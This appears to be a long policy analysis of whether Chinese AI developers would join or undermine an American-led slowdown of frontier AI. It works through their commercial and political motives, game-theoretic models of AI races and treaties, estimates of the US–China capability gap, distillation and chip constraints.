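Dropping the chip demands probably wouldn't bring Chinese developers in by itself. Gao and Gong rejected a slowdown in December for reasons that, as Kanchwala reports them, had nothing to do with chips. The demands make a Chinese endorsement politically very difficult, but a company that saw no reason to slow down would have declined anyway.

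### Freezing the race with China behind

If every developer agreed to stop improving its models tomorrow, the leader would keep its lead and its customers, while the developers behind it would have spent money trying to catch up and could no longer do so. A freeze would have been worse for Chinese developers in November 2026, when Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* estimated that their models might fall up to nine months behind, than in the spring.

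Besides pride, the Chinese start-ups have a financial reason not to slow down. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot had a combined annualised revenue of about $2 billion in August, against more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Huxiu. Investors nevertheless valued the Chinese companies at a higher multiple of revenue than the American ones, and Moonshot raised about $7.5 billion in 2026 alone. The start-ups have no older business to pay for training, so they depend on investors who expect better models to bring in more sales. The Huxiu article warned that funding would become harder to raise if revenue did not catch up with spending. A pause would make that problem arrive sooner.

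Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted by Qi, thinks American companies are calling for a slowdown because Chinese models have improved so fast. In Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), Liu Dian of Fudan University raised the concern that strict testing and outside audits cost money that established companies can spare and newer ones may not have, so even identical rules could slow the newer companies more.

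How much a company that is behind loses from a limit depends on the kind of limit. A cap on capability, like the threshold in Lifland and colleagues' definition of pacing, stops the leader first and lets everyone else catch up to the cap, so Chinese companies might gain from it. A limit on the rate of improvement would preserve the gap. The July letter specified neither, so a cautious company in second place had good reason to assume it would face a limit on the rate, which is worse for it.

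The record of signatures doesn't quite match this explanation. Alibaba and Tencent have large, profitable businesses and could survive a pause more easily than a start-up could, yet neither has signed the Seoul commitments. Two start-ups have: Z.ai at the summit and MiniMax the following February. Part of the answer may be that the commitments didn't stop any company from catching up with its rivals, so signing required little sacrifice. A start-up looking for customers abroad could also have hoped that signing would give it some credibility.

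### Open and cheap models

Chinese developers compete largely on price and openness. For the same task, Anthropic's most advanced model costs roughly 20 to 50 times as much as new models from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, according to UDN. A spring 2026 report cited by the Global Times put Chinese models at 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, more than the American share. About 70% of the modified models on the site are built on a Chinese one, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Users abroad matter to Chinese developers because their home market is still small. Huxiu puts annualised AI cloud revenue in China at only $7.3 billion.

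Some developers also support openness on principle. Liu's post is the best evidence of this, since he had little to gain from writing it. Zhu Youping of the State Information Center, a government research body, argues in HK01's *Anthropic聯手OpenAI呼籲放慢AI發展？* that openness helps safety because outsiders can audit open models. People who hold these views may see a slowdown led by Anthropic and OpenAI as a way to keep the best models closed and expensive for longer.

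It is hard to tell how committed Chinese developers are to openness as a principle. An expert surnamed Lee, in The Star's *Why US should adopt ‘Chinese approach’ in AI* (2025), said that any company trying to catch up naturally chooses openness to win users, whatever its nationality. If Lee is right, Chinese developers will become less open as they catch up. Moonshot has already begun using a custom licence for Kimi to earn money from the companies that build on it. Government support for openness may not last either. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's attitude to open releases.

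A developer could publish every model it makes and still train each one more slowly. Openness does conflict with other measures a pacing agreement would probably need, such as monitoring models in use or withdrawing a dangerous one. It therefore explains a refusal of those measures better than a refusal to slow down.

### A danger that seems further off

In *China is scared of AI* (2026), Kyle Chan writes that the leading American companies are intensely focused on recursive self-improvement and believe it may take off soon. Chinese companies are working on it too, but they have less computing power and have made slower progress, so they believe takeoff is a long way off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree. Chan asks why they would accept a slowdown to avoid a crisis that they don't think is imminent.

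Xu said much the same about his own industry, and some outside researchers agree. Stan quoted Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab as saying that people at American labs "may see more dangerous things" because progress there is faster and closer to the frontier. If so, Chinese and American researchers could be equally cautious and still disagree because they have observed different models.

The argument is older than the current models, however. In April 2023, China Daily (2023) quoted the view that Chinese companies were about two years behind GPT-4, so it was too early to worry about the risks, and that China should build its own large model. By 2026 the best Chinese models were close behind the American ones, and Xu still recommended that Chinese developers get closer before worrying. A company that reasons this way eventually has to say how close is close enough, and Xu did not.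 His advice also depends on developers having time to react once they feel the danger, which the American signers doubt.

Some people in China already think the danger is close. Panellists at the Hong Kong forum reportedly agreed that the industry is already dealing with recursive self-improvement. Liu, whose job is part of building AI, expects AI to match him at it within a year. Chan claims that the founders of Chinese AI companies don't warn of an existential threat, but Peng Zhang is an exception, given what he signed in 2025. Still, Chan's account fits how the typical Chinese company spends its money, and it is the only one of these explanations that a senior Chinese technology executive has given in his own words.

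### Waiting for the state

Chinese developers depend on their government in ways that American ones do not. Chan notes that most new models for the public must be registered and pass official tests before release. Most of the large companies that did not sign the Seoul commitments signed the Chinese ones, which came from a body under ministry guidance. After the Foreign Ministry criticised Amodei's essay on 14 September, a founder who praised it would have contradicted the government on a question about the United States.

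Some individuals seem to feel this pressure. Liu broke off his description of a communist future to say he was worried it wouldn't get past the censors. Chinese academics have also argued that companies should not lead on such questions. ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)* summarises an essay by Ruixiang Li of Xiamen University, who thinks American AI giants have become almost sovereign powers and that China should stop its own private companies from overriding the public interest. On that view, chief executives agreeing among themselves how fast AI should advance would be part of the problem.

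But the state has not stopped everyone. Zhipu signed at Seoul, and Peng Zhang signed the call for prohibition. Several Chinese experts supported the 2023 pause letter, and one warned that there were only a couple of years left, according to South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*. Chan mentions no official order to stay quiet in September 2026, and companies may have guessed what was wise. The evidence for this explanation is therefore circumstantial. It is most plausible for the period after 14 September, and we can infer little from it about what the companies would choose if officials left the decision to them.

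Official attitudes could also change. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) found that Chinese policy has moved back and forth between control and growth since 2017, depending on how the leadership saw the country's technological and economic position. If that pattern holds, companies are waiting for a government that is more likely to accept restrictions when it believes China is less far behind.

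### Do the calls serve American companies?

Most of the Chinese critics accuse the American companies of wanting a slowdown for their own benefit. The Global Times published the longest version of this argument on 18 September. Amodei's essay appeared the day after news that Anthropic planned to raise $100 billion in a share sale. The company had recently committed to buying more computing power, including more than $100 billion worth from Amazon over ten years. OpenAI had released a new flagship model that month. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, said the leaders were trying to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for everyone else.

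Some Americans also say that calls to slow down serve the companies making them. The *Global Times* quoted David Sacks, a former White House official, who called the proposal regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. According to a Chinese report by Zhang (2026), *为AI要不要踩刹车吵翻天，科技巨头们是来真的吗？*, the investor Michael Burry argued that a slowdown helps companies whose rivals are catching up, and that calling AI "so powerful it might be dangerous" is good advertising before a share sale. Altman had said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of safety concerns, which seems inconsistent with using those concerns to sell shares. Burry responded that talk of slowing down gives the companies an excuse for weaker growth.

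Ma Jihua told Qi that no company would actually slow down, because each wants the others to do so while it keeps going. His prediction was wrong, although Anthropic's delay was short. Faisal reported that on 30 November Amodei disclosed a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, and Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed internal development "at a real competitive cost".

Qi's article contains a weaker form of the accusation. President Trump had dismissed the slowdown campaign as a conspiracy that could let China get ahead, and the experts Qi interviewed concluded that his officials and the AI companies both wanted to contain China. If asking for a slowdown and refusing one both count as containment, it is hard to imagine an American position that would contradict the theory. Zhang, writing for ChinaTalk, thinks that Chinese analysts tend to look for a coordinated plot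 and underestimate how sincerely Americans hold these beliefs and how much they disagree.

The motive behind the calls wouldn't settle whether the danger is real, and the critics' own government has warned of it. Premier Li Qiang warned in June 2026 of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*, and President Xi spoke of loss of control in July. On the day the Foreign Ministry complained of fearmongering, a Chinese standards body published a safety framework stating that AI was tending towards recursive self-improvement and that its speed might exceed human control. Li and Xi spoke before Amodei's essay appeared, and officials must have drafted most of the framework before then too, so they can't all have been repeating an American sales pitch.

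That refutes the claim that American companies invented the risk, but it doesn't show that Beijing should support their remedy. Much of the official concern in China is about other dangers. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI risk the same weekend as Amodei's, but he wrote mainly about hostile forces using AI against China's political system and infrastructure. Zhu Youping sees real anxiety about safety on the American side, mixed with obvious commercial motives, and that seems about right to me.

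The remaining disagreement is about when to act. Gao would restrict a system that can exceed its design or rewrite its own goals, which is close to what the American signers fear. The signers want to be able to slow down before anyone builds such a system, while Gao would regulate the dangerous cases and leave general progress alone. His approach works only if developers can recognise those cases in time. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the Hong Kong session, warned that even frontier developers might not foresee that a model was about to go beyond its limits.

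## When can one developer outside an agreement undo it?

A developer outside a pacing agreement can undo it in two ways. Its progress can put the members at such a disadvantage that they give up, or it can build the dangerous system itself while they hold back. An outsider that does neither is only free-riding, meaning it benefits from the members' restraint without accepting the same limits. Members may resent this but still be better off keeping the agreement than abandoning it. So whether Chinese developers could undo an American slowdown depends on how hard the two sides compete and on which harms the members want to prevent.

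### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two developers must each choose whether to slow down or race, without knowing the other's choice. If both slow down, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other slows down and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both slowed down. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. *Pacing the Frontier* describes much the same situation.

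A fine of 2 for racing would solve the problem, since racing would then bring 2 or −1, less than slowing down brings in either case. Companies in one country can sometimes arrange such a penalty through a contract that courts will enforce, but states can't. The economist Scott Barrett explained in a report for the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, that nobody can make a state defend itself before the International Court of Justice or accept the court's punishment. An agreement between states therefore has to give each of them its own reasons to stay in.

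Players who meet repeatedly can also punish one another later. In the harshest version of this threat, everyone slows down until one player races, and then everyone races forever. In theory, this can keep any number of players cooperating. But Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, objected that after a breach all the players would do better to forgive it and start again. If they can talk, they probably will forgive it, so a player tempted to cheat has little reason to fear the threat.

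### Barrett's self-enforcing agreements

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked what treaties can achieve when no third party enforces them. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Membership is settled only when both conditions hold, so a treaty that outsiders still want to join doesn't qualify, even though it is presumably a good one.

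In Barrett's example for the FAO, ten identical countries share a polluted resource. Without an agreement, each gets 3,800. If two of them agree to maximise their joint benefit, they get 4,000 each, while the eight outsiders, who have done nothing extra, get 4,600. A third country can join without losing anything, because it would also get 4,600 as a member. A fourth would get 5,600 inside the agreement but 6,200 outside, so it stays out and the agreement stops at three members. Together the ten countries then get 57,200, compared with 38,000 without an agreement and 200,000 if all of them cooperated.

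Members in this example have some leverage over one another, because it is in the group's interest to clean up more when a country joins and less when one leaves. In a large group, though, one departure barely affects the others, so they cut back only slightly and the country that left loses little.

In the 1998 paper's simpler model, each country either cooperates or doesn't. A country that cooperates pays a fixed cost and gives every country the same benefit. Barrett found that the stable number of members is the smallest whole number greater than the cost divided by the benefit.

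### Five developers

The same model works for AI companies. Imagine five identical developers. Each one that slows down makes the world a little safer, which is worth 1 to each of the five, including itself, but it loses 2.5 in sales and progress. If nobody slows down, everyone gets 0. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The example also assumes that developers slow down fully or not at all, that everyone can see who has slowed, that members keep their promises, and that developers don't pay each other.

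The five developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each one that slows down adds 1 to every developer's payoff, including its own, but loses 2.5. A developer that slows down alone gets 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so no developer does this. If all five slow down, each gets 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, but if one goes back to racing while the other four continue to go slowly, it gets 4.

Now suppose that three of the five developers form a pact that dissolves if it has fewer than three members. Each member gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and each of the two outsiders gets 3. If a member leaves, the pact dissolves and that member gets 0 instead of 0.5. An outsider that joins gets 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 instead of 3. No developer gains by leaving or joining, so the pact meets both of Barrett's conditions. The five developers get 7.5 in total, compared with 12.5 if they had all slowed down.

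A minimum of five, meant to get every developer in, would not be believable. If one developer left, the rule would require the other four to abandon the agreement, even though they could get 1.5 each by continuing. They would have good reason to ignore the rule, and the developer thinking of leaving would know that. A minimum of three is believable because if one of three members left, the other two would get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 each by continuing.

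Some real treaties contain rules of this type. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* describes one that any signatory can end with nine months' notice if a violation goes unresolved. More commonly, a treaty has an entry-into-force condition, the minimum membership it needs before it binds anyone. Barrett noticed that most treaties end up with more parties than this minimum, and concluded that the condition usually does more to help countries coordinate than to stop free-riding.

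The two outsiders in the example get six times as much as the members, but they don't undo the pact, because the members still prefer 0.5 to nothing. It is less clear how the five would decide who has to join, since each would rather be one of the two outsiders. Barrett compared this stage to a game of chicken. Each hopes the others will join, but if too few do, joining becomes worthwhile.

Barrett also concluded that everyone in his model cooperates only when cooperation achieves little. If each developer gave up 4.5 to slow down, instead of 2.5, the smallest workable pact would include all five developers, but each would gain only 0.5 from it.

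### When the outsider is a rival

In the example so far, outsiders enjoy a safer world without taking anything from the members. American developers worry about a worse outcome, that a rival will overtake them. We can add this to the example by having each member lose r for every outsider. For a company, r is mostly lost customers, and for a government it could be lost military advantage. With k members, each member gets k − 2.5 − r(5 − k). The table shows the results if the members keep slowing down.

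| Members | Each outsider gets | Each member gets if r = 0 | Each member gets if r = 1 | Each member gets if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −0.5 | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | no outsiders | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

At r = 1, three members would get 3 − 2.5 − 2 = −1.5 each, so they would do better to race. Four members would get 4 − 2.5 − 1 = 0.5 each, which makes four the smallest workable pact, with one developer free-riding. At r = 2, even four members would lose, at 4 − 2.5 − 2 = −0.5 each, so the pact works only with all five. A pact of three fails once rivalry (r) exceeds just 0.25, and a pact of four fails once it exceeds 1.5.

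At r = 2, then, the developer that would have been a free-rider can block the agreement, because the other four would rather race than slow down without it. But rivalry also discourages leaving. A developer that leaves the five-member pact now gets 0 instead of 2.5, because the others would dissolve it. If all five developers want to slow down, their pact could therefore be more stable when rivalry is strong than when it is mild.

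Suppose one of the five developers thinks the danger is distant, as many in Chinese companies seem to, and values each slowdown at 0.4 instead of 1. Joining would bring it 5 × 0.4 − 2.5 = −0.5, so it refuses. Its veto ends the agreement at r = 2, though its refusal would hardly have mattered at r = 0, since three of the others could have gone ahead.

The other four could buy its consent. If each gave it 0.2, the reluctant developer would have 0.3 and the rest would keep 2.3 each. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, studied a similar bargain between states, in which the lagging state gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. But a developer that would have joined anyway can pretend to be reluctant and ask for the payment too. The chip controls that Amodei wants would do the opposite of such offers, withholding technology instead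 of sharing it.

Real outsiders also differ in how much business they can take from the members. A start-up whose models are years behind would win few customers from OpenAI if OpenAI slowed down, so its r would be close to 0. Signing up every company on a long list therefore matters much less than signing up the few that could overtake the leaders.

### Total restraint and the least careful developer

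The example assumes that each developer's slowdown helps by the same amount, whatever other developers do. Many environmental harms work like this. A country that stays outside a climate treaty adds emissions to the total, but it doesn't cancel other countries' cuts. Some effects of AI probably work this way too. If several companies release new products more slowly, workers and schools have longer to adjust, even if one company continues as before.

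Other harms depend on the least careful developer. If an uncontrollable AI system would be a catastrophe wherever it appeared, one careless developer could cause that catastrophe even if all the others were cautious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that developers willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first, because building a powerful system is faster and easier without safety work. It cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on general AI in 37 countries, several of them belonging to people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programmes probably couldn't train a frontier model today, so far fewer than 72 developers are likely to be capable of causing this kind of harm.

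In a variant of the five-developer example, a single benefit worth 5 to each developer replaces the separate benefits and arrives only if all five slow down. If only four slow down, they lose 2.5 each and gain nothing, so each of the five has a veto even without rivalry (r = 0). But the temptation to free-ride also disappears. If the other four slow down, the fifth gets 2.5 by joining them and 0 by racing, so it is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

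How far behind an outsider is also matters. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two companies that face a shared risk of disaster. That risk depends only on how far the more advanced company has moved beyond what safety research can handle, so the company that is behind can keep racing without increasing the danger until it takes the lead. On this view, leaders who slow down without the outsider reduce the risk, but only until the outsider catches up.

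Open-weight models complicate this for harms from misuse. Criminals don't need the best model, only one that is good enough and lacks safeguards, so the least careful developer could be one some way behind the frontier.

Safety research is different again, because one contributor can sometimes do enough for everybody. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a report with Western and Chinese co-authors, explains that companies tend to spend too little on safety because everyone shares the benefits while the company that does the work bears the cost. But the report also discusses what economists call a privileged group, whose members gain so much from a public good that they will provide it whatever others contribute. A rich developer or government might pay for safety research for this reason and give the results to its rivals. It can't slow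 down on its rivals' behalf, so pacing still needs their cooperation.

### Two models of an AI race

In Barrett's analysis, countries decide only whether to cooperate. In models of AI races, competitors also decide how much risk to accept, and a rival's position in the race can change that decision.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as planned. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and everyone gets 0. If it does, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

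Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader, with safety level s, is ahead by an amount Δ. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The second team does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can't be any safer than that without giving it a reason to overtake. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.5, it is 50%. A closer rival makes this race more dangerous, unless the lead is still large enough for the leader to be completely safe.

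Extra teams usually increase the danger. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and e = 1, the paper's formulas give a 67% overall chance of disaster for two teams and 83% for five. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chances fall to 50% and 80%. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information increased the risk. This seems to weaken the case for verification, which would show rivals how close they are.

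But the teams in their model choose once and can't respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh let companies change speed at any time, and found that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. A company that can conceal its best models for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems more realistic for an agreement that lasts years.

The results for close rivals are less simple in the other model, from Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). Two states compete over many rounds to use a new technology first. In each round, a state can use the technology or wait in the hope of understanding it better. A more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but also makes a disaster that harms both states more likely. A state that has fully mastered the technology can use it without risk. The winner gets 0, the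 loser gets −e, and both get −1 after a disaster. Since e is less than 1, both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

Whether a close race is more dangerous depends on how hostile the states are and how good the laggard's technology is. If hostility is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning with its current technology, it waits while it is behind. If it catches up, both states start using versions of the technology they don't fully understand, and the risk rises. If the states are very hostile and the laggard's technology is good enough to win with, it gambles while it is behind. Catching up would then reduce the risk, because it could get the same performance more safely. Stafford and colleagues compare the dangerous laggard to a runner who can still win, but only by cutting corners.

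The two models disagree partly because Armstrong and colleagues assume that the leader always wins when everyone's capability is known. The second team can push the leader to take risks, but it never gambles on unsafe development to get ahead. Some evidence suggests that people do gamble when they are losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. Players in a simplified experiment are very different from DeepSeek's managers, but the result fits the model in which a trailing developer gambles better than the one in which it waits.

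A bigger American lead might not make an agreement safer to start without China. A very large lead might persuade Chinese developers that they can't win, but a smaller one could leave them desperate and still able to win. Stafford and colleagues warn against applying their results too generally and suggest that reducing enmity may work better than adjusting the gap. Both papers support that suggestion, since more enmity never makes the race safer in either model.

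According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, making a very risky technology somewhat safer can tempt states to use it when they would otherwise have held back, which cancels some or all of the safety benefit.

### What if the winner loses too?

Some researchers deny that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. In that dilemma, a developer that races alone gets the best result, but in practice it may get one of the worst if it can't control what it builds. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing undermine themselves. Advocates of a US race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. On those same assumptions, a race could provoke a great-power war or end with nobody in control of the AI.

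Developers have more reason to slow down if racing endangers the racer too. Suppose that in the two-developer game from the start of this section, any racing, by one developer or both, creates a risk of catastrophe that lowers each developer's expected payoff by 2. Racing alone now yields 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 from slowing down together. But if the rival races, slowing down yields −2 and racing yields −1. Each developer does best by matching the other, so each will slow down if it trusts the other to do the same. If a second racer added enough to the danger, slowing down would be better even when the rival raced.

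*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses this possibility for two states, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states consider losing control bad enough compared with losing the race, both pause out of self-interest. If they don't, both race, which is most likely when they are level. In one of two intermediate cases, both would prefer a joint pause, but each fears that the other will take advantage of it. In the other, the leader pauses but the laggard races, because it sees a chance to get ahead and doesn't fear the consequences enough to pause.

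Fudenberg and Koh reached a similar result for companies that care only about profit. The companies race when the risk of disaster is low, but permanent racing is not stable when the risk is high. Between these levels, either racing or pacing can be stable, depending on what each company expects the other to do. In one of their examples, two companies that start even would each get a payoff of 0.40 if both paced themselves and 0.345 if both raced. Yet a company with a small lead over a rival that always races does slightly better by racing at once than by slowing down until the rival catches up.

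One developer outside an agreement can undo it, even though racing isn't always in a developer's interest. When restraint depends on trust, doubt about a single important rival may be enough to start everyone racing. Fear of a shared disaster doesn't reliably prevent this. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites the Cold War, when both superpowers kept building nuclear weapons that might have destroyed them both, because each feared falling behind.

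Developers act on their own estimates of the danger, which differ. A developer that puts the expected loss from catastrophe at 0.5 instead of 2 still expects to get 3.5 by racing alone and only 3 by slowing down with its rival, so it is in a prisoner's dilemma even if the rival isn't. Chinese developers who think the danger is distant may be in this position. A trustworthy American promise to slow down wouldn't change such a developer's choice. Evidence that the expected loss was greater than 1 would, as long as the developer also trusted the Americans to keep their promise.

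## Would Chinese developers slow down if American ones did?

Chinese developers would probably slow down to some extent, but not by choice. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 some American companies slowed their releases because of security risks, while Chinese developers pressed ahead and tuned their open-weight models for cybersecurity work. But if Chinese companies get much of their progress from American models, they will have less to learn once those models improve more slowly. Depending on how much Chinese companies rely on American models, an American slowdown could eliminate the United States' lead within six months or hardly reduce it.

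### How far behind are Chinese models?

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, calculated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones on 3 December 2026. Nearly all the largest and most capable open-weight models are Chinese, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, so this gap is a fair guide to how far behind Chinese developers are, though it leaves out closed Chinese models.

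Raschka uses a fixed version of an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, because the company keeps changing the tests in its main index. For each open-weight model, he measures the lag between the public release of a closed model that scored at least as well and the date the developer published the open model's weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had matched 64 days before Moonshot published the weights, according to the Japanese news site Gigazine. Nobody had released a better open-weight model by 3 December, so the lag had grown by a day each day to reach 93 days. By then, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 368.

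Chinese developers are further behind in cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI has a general index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and a separate version for cybersecurity. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the best open-weight model on the cybersecurity version, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months in July, when it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025.

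The apparent gap between Chinese and American developers depends heavily on the choice of tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, beating both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That result alone would suggest that Z.ai had caught up. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of roughly four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret ones. A developer can prepare for a public test, deliberately or by training on web pages that discuss it. The writer of Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, suspects that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, but thinks it would be naive to attribute their results to that alone.

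Stanford's March 2026 figure, which showed the best American model only 2.7% ahead, is now out of date. It also measured a gap between two scores, which Hajdari reported as 39 points, and that gap can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores were rising.

### Models that nobody outside can test

All these measures compare models that the public can use. American companies finish models months before releasing them and never release some, so the best closed model in a public comparison may be well behind the best one in existence. For this reason, Epoch AI inferred in May that the real lag might exceed its estimate of four months, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Chinese developers presumably have unreleased models too, but they have less computing power to train them.

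A slowdown would make this problem worse. If American companies delayed their releases but kept improving their models internally, Chinese models would appear to catch up while the true gap stayed the same or grew. If American companies slowed their research too, the public figures might look much the same, so someone watching only those figures couldn't tell whether American companies had lost their lead or still held it with unreleased models.

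People inside the companies know more, but they have their own interests. Dario Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Epoch AI's October estimate is at the bottom of that range, so either Chinese developers narrowed the gap over the summer or Amodei was comparing them with something Epoch AI couldn't test.

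### How much comes from distillation?

Through distillation, a developer can pick up skills that took another company far more computation to produce. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models through about 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges. Chan (2026) told Congress that OpenAI and Google have documented similar campaigns, run through scattered accounts that hid who was behind them. In late July, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its own accusations and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models.

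Chinese officials have mostly given political replies. The commerce ministry complained in September about technological hegemony, though it may not have been replying to the distillation charge. The complaint may be fair about American motives, but it doesn't settle how much the Chinese companies learned. People also disagree about whether distillation is wrong. @IT notes that American companies complain of a breach of their terms of service, not their copyright, because the law on who owns a model's weights is unsettled.

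If each of the sixteen million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the pieces of words that models process, they would total 32 billion tokens. That would add little to the first stage of training, when a model learns from trillions of tokens of general text. It would be a large supply for post-training, the later stage in which developers teach the model to follow instructions, write code and work through problems.

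Some of the most impressive recent Chinese gains came from post-training. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai said GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. It describes the same pattern in DeepSeek's V4 Flash. These gains could have come from training on American models' answers, but they could also have come without an outside teacher, since a developer can do much of its post-training by having a model practise on tasks that a computer can mark. Anthropic's February accusation did not name Z.ai, which went on to make the best open-weight model for cybersecurity.

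Chinese developers can also follow American ones without distillation, because a company that knows a method works can skip many of the failed experiments that led to it. In September 2024, OpenAI showed with its o1 model that training a model to reason at length before answering brought large gains. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way and rivalled o1. Blocking accounts would not stop this kind of learning, but a slowdown at the frontier would limit it, because there would be fewer new results to learn from.

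### Methods and chips of their own

Chinese developers have also made advances that they did not take from American models. Their best-known work makes models cheaper to train and run. A standard language model compares each token with every token before it, so the computation required grows steeply as texts get longer. DeepSeek's sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, Z.ai modified this method for GLM-5.2 to reduce the computation further, which let the model handle longer texts. Moonshot developed a different method that can handle up to a million tokens at much lower cost.

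Another technique, quantisation, stores a model's parameters less precisely. A trillion parameters take up two terabytes at 16 bits each but half a terabyte at 4 bits. American companies use quantisation too, but Chan says it is much more central to Chinese research because Chinese companies have fewer chips.

Chan concludes that distillation can improve a model only so far and doesn't fully explain how Chinese companies built world-class ones. American researchers recognise these companies' published work as original, and some of their techniques have become central to American models, as the newsletter essay *America First* points out. Z.ai's use of DeepSeek's method also suggests that Chinese developers would keep learning from one another if they had less to learn from Americans. Still, most of these advances let a company do the same thing for less, so they are weaker evidence that Chinese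 developers could find the next large gain in capability first.

Chinese developers would need computing power to keep advancing if American ones slowed down, and that is where they are weakest. Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and Chan puts the 2026 plans of the four largest American cloud and internet companies at $650 billion. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*, executives at a conference in Beijing early in 2026 cited limited computing capacity and American export controls as major obstacles and said American infrastructure was ten to a hundred times larger. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the odds of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist,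 thought China could realistically catch up in that time, but he saw the lack of advanced chipmaking machines as the main technical hurdle.

Machines that use extreme ultraviolet light print the finest circuits, and American-led controls stop Chinese chipmakers from buying them. The chipmakers instead use older machines and print each layer in several passes, which spoils more chips and raises the cost of the rest. Even so, Chinese chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, where Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023. Chinese manufacturers hope to raise their output of advanced chips fivefold within one or two years. Chan believes Chinese companies have also used data centres abroad and smuggled chips.

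Export controls could be a bargaining tool in talks with China, and they already make it harder for Chinese developers to replace American research with their own experiments. Chan expects this effect to weaken because the controls have also pushed China to build a chip industry that doesn't need American technology. A Chinese company that couldn't keep up its pace without American research in 2026 might be able to by 2029, so a short American slowdown is safer for the American lead than a long one.

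### How long would an American lead last?

A calculation shows why the source of Chinese progress matters. Let L be the leaders' advantage, measured in months of progress at their normal pace, which we set to 1. If the leaders slow to a pace p and the followers advance at a faster pace q, the gap shrinks by q − p each month and closes in L/(q − p) months.

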